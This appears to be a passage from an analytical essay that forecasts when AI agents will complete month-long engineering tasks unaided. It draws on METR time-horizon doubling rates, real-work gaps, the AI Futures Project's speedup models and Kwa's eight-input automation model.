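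AI has recently achieved test results in mathematics earlier than forecast, but this is not true of tests in general, even if the use of AI without supervision tends to come later than forecast. Simon's chess forecast was 29 years too early. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored a 2016 survey of 352 experts and found that they had placed six milestones too early and six too late.

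The largest recent comparison also shows no strong tendency to overestimate or underestimate progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people, half of whom expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030. The group's median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, and the result was 80.9%. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they expected 40% and the result was 40.7%. For a cybersecurity benchmark, they expected 62% and the result was 82%.

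The same people badly underestimated how much customers would pay. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have $16 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave an outdated starting figure, which explains part of the error, but tripling the correct figure would still have given only about $19 billion. Companies have often adopted AI faster than even enthusiasts expected when a person stays in charge.

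The evidence that unsupervised use comes late is stronger. Simon's forecast about programmers, Hinton's about radiologists and Brin's about cars all fit this pattern. A forecast from late 2025 allows a closer test because it covers both supervised and unsupervised use. Writing for Redwood Research, Greenblatt set out what Anthropic should expect to see if "powerful AI" were to arrive in early 2027. By September 2026, engineers would be about five times as fast, and agents would usually complete engineering tasks that take a person many months.

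In October 2026, Anthropic's research staff estimated their own speedup at about 12 times, more than twice the figure in this very fast scenario. But without help, OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of the research tasks that take people four to eight hours. The two figures come from different companies and the first is a rough self-estimate, but the speedup with people in charge seems to have kept up with the scenario, while agents working alone are far behind it.

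The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is an exception. Kevin Buzzard began a project to formalise the theorem in 2024, with five years of funding, and aimed to complete only part of the proof in that time. Anthropic's agents finished a complete proof in 2026, and people wrote almost none of it. A program could check every line, so people had little need to supervise the agents. Unsupervised use of AI seems to come late mainly when mistakes are serious and no automatic check can find them. Work on a checkout page fits that description better than translating code from one programming language to another.

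These cases are few, and famous failures are easier to remember than forecasts that quietly came true. The State of AI Report, an annual review, provides a more complete record because it grades all its own predictions. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 failed. This gives a rough idea of how often specialists are right about the next year, but the forecasts didn't include probabilities, so we can't tell whether the forecasters were overconfident.

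Overconfidence may be a more common error than optimism or pessimism. In *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, Carlini (2025) asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answer, and was surprised by how narrow many were. Some people were 90% sure that the most valuable AI companies would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. The AI Futures Project made a similar mistake when its model assigned a probability of less than 4% to a speedup that the project accepted three months later.

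## Making a dated forecast from the evidence

A forecast is useful only if later evidence can show how wrong it was, so it needs a precise claim, a date and a probability. One version of the claim about delegated tasks is that a leading AI company routinely gives its agents engineering tasks that would take one of its engineers a month, and the agents complete four in five of them without human help. A working month is about 167 hours (2,000 hours a year divided by 12).

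The wording of a forecast can change its date by years. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% time horizon on software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy and cheap to check at around 20 times the one METR measures. Even the 12-hour horizon of early 2026 would be 240 hours on these tasks, so agents can probably already complete half of the month-long ones, though an ordinary sample of a company's work is harder.

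### From a week to a month

In November 2026 the longest horizon on METR's tasks was about a working week, or 40 hours. The wait until it reaches 167 hours is

wait = doubling time × log₂(167/40).

The horizon has to double about twice (2.06 times) to reach a month. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, that takes 7.4 months from METR's update on 20 November, which gives July 2027. At 131 days, METR's estimate for models released since 2023, it takes nine months, which gives August 2027. At the original doubling time of seven months, it takes 14.4 months, which gives February 2028.

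The starting value is uncertain too, since METR thinks a different selection of tasks could double or halve a horizon. An error of that size moves each date by one doubling time.

### Correcting for messy work

If agents' horizon on real work is *g* times shorter than on METR's tasks, it must double another log₂ *g* times to reach the same length. Naam's factor of 33 adds five doublings, which take 18 months at the recent rate, 22 months at 131 days each, and 35 months at the original rate.

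That factor compares horizons at 80% success. At 50%, the level METR uses for its headline figure, OpenAI's internal results imply a gap of a factor of about 18. Redwood Research estimates a gap of only a factor of two or three on randomly selected tasks at AI companies. The table shows when agents would complete half of a company's month-long tasks for each size of gap.

| Doubling time | No gap | Gap of 3 | Gap of 18 | Gap of 33 |
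|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | July 2027 | December 2027 | October 2028 | January 2029 |
| 131 days | August 2027 | March 2028 | February 2029 | June 2029 |
| 7 months | February 2028 | January 2029 | July 2030 | January 2031 |

The correction should include any part of the gap that comes from METR timing newcomers to a project, because the claim is about a month of work for the company's own engineers. It shouldn't count impossible tasks. If 15% of the tasks that OpenAI's employees delegated were impossible, excluding them reduces the gap from 18 to about 11 and makes the dates two to five months earlier.

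All these dates assume that the gap stays the same size. If it grows, the horizon on real work doubles more slowly than the horizon on METR's tasks. OpenAI's internal 50% horizon doubled about every five months between March and October 2026. Going from its October value of 2 hours 13 minutes to 167 hours takes 6.2 doublings, so at that pace agents would reach the target in mid-2029, when the gap would have grown to about 80. With a constant gap of 18 and a doubling time of 3.6 months, they would reach it in October 2028.

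### Adding reliability and adoption

The claim requires 80% success, which is harder to reach than 50%. In Ord's original model, with a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, so reaching a given task length at 80% success takes 1.6 more doublings than at 50%. With the curve that Hamilton fitted, the 80% horizon is less than a sixth of the 50% horizon, so it takes 2.7 more doublings. Hamilton's curve agrees better with OpenAI's figures. For a 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes, it gives an 80% horizon of 20 minutes, close to the 16 minutes those figures imply.

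The company then has to start using the ability. At Anthropic, Claude's share of merged code rose from a few per cent to more than 80% in about 16 months. The models also improved greatly meanwhile, so adoption alone must have taken less time. Six months is a reasonable guess for an AI company that gets new models first. A bank would probably need longer, partly because of the cost. Udinmwen reports that AI researchers are using up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents.

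With a doubling time of 131 days, a gap of 18 and Hamilton's curve, the calculation is

2.06 + 4.17 + 2.73 = 8.96 doublings,

which take about 39 months. Adding six months for adoption gives August 2030.

In a faster case, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, a gap of 3, Ord's original model and three months for adoption, the forecast is September 2028. In a slower case, with a doubling time of seven months, a gap of 33, Hamilton's curve and a year for adoption, it is August 2033.

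The actual date could fall outside those two dates, because the doubling time could drop below 3.6 months or the gap could keep growing. Past forecasters' ranges were often too narrow, which is another reason to widen this one. A sensible forecast from these inputs puts the median in 2030, with an 80% chance that the date falls between early 2028 and the late 2030s. The range is longer on the late side because a growing gap can delay the date by many years, while even very fast progress can bring it forward by at most about three and a half years.

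### The input that moves the date most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at the values that gave August 2030.

| Input | Values tried | Resulting dates |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 3.6 to 7 months | January 2030 to August 2032 |
| Gap on real work | 3 to 33 | September 2029 to November 2030 |
| Time for adoption | 3 to 12 months | May 2030 to February 2031 |
| Present horizon | 80 to 20 hours | March to December 2030 |
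| Cost of 80% reliability | 1.6 to 2.7 doublings | March to August 2030 |

The doubling time affects the forecast date most, and each correction increases its effect by adding more doublings. An extra month per doubling delays the date by two months without any corrections, and by nine months if the corrections leave nine doublings to go.

This claim depends on the doubling time for real work at 80% success, which nobody knows. OpenAI's figures imply that its internal 80% horizon rose from 13 to 16 minutes in seven months. At that rate, it doubles every 23 months, and agents would not reach a one-month horizon until late 2044. But the 13-minute figure, for March, is extrapolated from success rates of 23% on shorter tasks and 13% on longer ones. If the rate on longer tasks had been 15%, the March horizon would have been under six minutes and the doubling time between four and five months.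 That difference of two percentage points moves the forecast by well over a decade, so another year of such data from several companies would improve the forecast more than any refinement of the formula.

### Forecasting from speedups instead

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead at the AI Futures Project have moved away from time horizons and now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Their milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI system that a leading company would value more than all its human software engineers.

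A speedup of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they assume that the speedup minus 1 grows exponentially. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present speedup of 2, a doubling time of five months and a speedup of 20 for an Automated Coder. The wait is then

5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

which gives May 2028.

This method avoids deciding which time horizon an Automated Coder needs, but its result depends heavily on the estimate of today's speedup. If the true speedup in August was 1.2, the higher of the two estimates from METR's second trial with developers, the same formula gives May 2029. If engineers at Anthropic were already working 12 times as fast in October, as its research staff estimated for themselves, it gives February 2027.

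The project's full model also uses time horizons and company revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's capability index. Each forecaster chose their own inputs and then adjusted the model's output by judgement. Their August forecasts for an Automated Coder were:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
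| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Three people using the same model disagree by two years about the median and by 40 years about the 90% date. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. For similar reasons, Halstead lowered the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%.

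Kokotajlo was more confident, partly because he got nearly the same date whether he extrapolated from speedups, revenue or time horizons. He guessed the inputs for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Lifland and colleagues say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but accept that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

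### The November revision

After METR's assessment of Anthropic, the project moved its forecast dates earlier. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. A company would rather rely on such a system alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. This milestone is harder to reach than the Automated Coder. In August, even Kokotajlo gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

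Part of the revision comes from simple extrapolations. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing promising experiments, gives a date of July or September 2027. Extending the speedups reported by Anthropic's staff gives mid-2028. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated. He projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

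The project also used its full model, which runs many simulations with different inputs. The forecasters kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, and in those the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates were later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than was typical of the first set.

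Filtering is a reasonable way to use new evidence when the model is roughly right. But this model gave a speedup that large a very low probability, so the filter keeps only unusual simulations. When a result is that unlikely under a model, the model's structure may be wrong as well as its inputs, and the simulations that happen to match one number may be wrong about what comes next. The group looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion. The 1.7 figure is also disputed, and if much of the acceleration came from a one-off advance in training, the filter selects the wrong simulations.

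The 2030 median from time horizons is therefore based on how often agents finish work alone, while the project's 2027 dates are based on how much faster people work with agents. In 2026, the speedup for people improved much more than the rate at which agents finished work alone. A reader who thinks that assisted speed leads quickly to unassisted work has reason to forecast a date closer to the project's.

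### A model with eight inputs

The project's original model has 33 inputs. Thomas Kwa, who led METR's first time-horizon study, found that changing one of them, which sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. His simpler alternative, presented in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), has eight inputs and doesn't use time horizons.

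Let *f* be the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can do, *L* human labour, *C* computing power and *S* the efficiency of AI software. Software improves at the rate

(*L*/(1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ* × *S*^(1 − *β*).

The first term is Amdahl's law with infinitely fast AI. The exponents *α* and *ζ* set how much extra labour and computing help, and a higher *β* means improvements get harder to find more quickly.

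The share *f* follows an S-curve:

*f* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*v*(ln *CS* − ln *E*))).

*CS* is the "effective" computing power behind the best AI, calculated as computing power times efficiency. *E* is the effective computing power at which AI can do half the tasks. If *v* is low, models must improve a great deal to take over each further share of the work. *f* never quite reaches 100%.

Kwa's median date for 99% automation is in 2032, and a rough calculation shows why. Going from 50% to 99% requires ln *CS* to rise by 4.6/*v*. Kwa puts 1/*v* between 1.5 and 4.2, and the middle of that range gives a rise of 13.1, or almost a 500,000-fold increase in effective computing. In early 2026, Kwa assumed that efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing 2.6-fold. Effective computing therefore grows 13-fold a year, which adds 2.56 to ln *CS*, so the full rise takes about five years. Kwa's model adds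 more time because it starts below 50% in most simulations and lets the growth of computing and staff slow after 2029.

Kwa assumed that AI could do 25% to 50% of the tasks in January 2026, a speedup of 1.3 to 2. By October, Cotra estimated a speedup of about ten for Anthropic's researchers, which corresponds to 90%. Starting from 90% in October 2026, with the same growth rates, the calculation reaches 99% in mid-2029. Different estimates of today's speedup can therefore explain about three years of the gap between METR's date and the AI Futures Project's. Much of the rest comes from Kwa's caution about the last stage of automation, since the project's model allows AI to take over coding completely.

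The model's dates depend most on *v* and *β*. Kwa thinks it is hard to build a reasonable model in which superhuman AI researchers arrive after 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. He hasn't tested the model on years before 2025, because AI did too little of the research then to provide a test.

### Where the sceptics differ

Naam's critique of these forecasts gives no date for automation, but his two main points affect the calculation differently. His headline figure is a gap of a factor of 33, which delays a month-long horizon by only 18 months at the recent doubling time if it stays constant. He also argues that the gap is growing, and if that continues, the delay has no fixed limit. Redwood Research disagrees on both points, seeing a gap of a factor of two or three that isn't growing rapidly. Naam measures the gap against OpenAI's internal success rates, while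 Redwood relies on a judgement about AI companies in general, so the disagreement may shrink once more companies publish what OpenAI has.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the forecasters about a later step, because they expect people to keep deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. That adds little time to the forecast for month-long tasks, since a manager can choose the task and check the finished work, but it could add decades to the forecast for companies needing no engineers, however fast the time horizon grows. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor also told MIT Technology Review he wasn't surprised by how poorly models did on METR's new open-ended tasks.

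OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028, which falls between the camps' forecasts. A company's target is weak evidence about when it will succeed, but OpenAI says it met its previous target, the research intern, on time.

### What could break the trend

If something slows progress, it will most likely be the cost of computing power. In Kwa's model, computing power grows 2.6-fold a year at first, but only twofold in 2030 and less after that. If computing power accounts for 54% of the growth in time horizons, as one earlier estimate implies, then halving its growth rate on a logarithmic scale would lengthen a 3.6-month doubling time to 4.9 months. This would hardly affect a forecast for 2027, but it would greatly affect the slower cases, which still need several doublings after 2030.

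AI could also speed up its own development. Suppose the first doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The nine doublings in the central case then take 26 months instead of 39, and the date moves from August 2030 to July 2029. If each doubling takes 10% longer instead, they take 58 months and the date moves to March 2032. With a 10% reduction each time, any number of doublings would fit into 43 months. No real process can keep speeding up like this forever, but the example shows why a small assumption about acceleration can largely determine a forecast based on time horizons.

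This feedback may have started earlier than some forecasters expected. *METR Time Horizons* suggested that AI would need a horizon of about six months to double the pace of a company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic was already progressing about twice as fast as before when the longest measured horizon was about a week, although AI probably caused only part of that speedup.

Cotra points out that naively extrapolating the feedback leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious and divides the loop into three links: better AI provides more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better AI. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he used to. The second is less certain, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. A doubling of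 progress without a matching increase in computing power rules out the strictest form of this limit, but the limit could still take effect later.

Davidson therefore changed his forecast of when AI will automate its own research by a lot, but only moderately changed his estimate of the chance that progress will then keep accelerating. AI could automate most software engineering even if the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research soon weakened.

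A deliberate slowdown would delay all these dates. Lifland and colleagues assume there won't be a substantial one, though they also call for the industry to pause. A forecast of what will actually happen has to include the chance of a pause. A 20% chance of a two-year pause makes the average date about five months later, but it has a much larger effect on the chance of a very late date.
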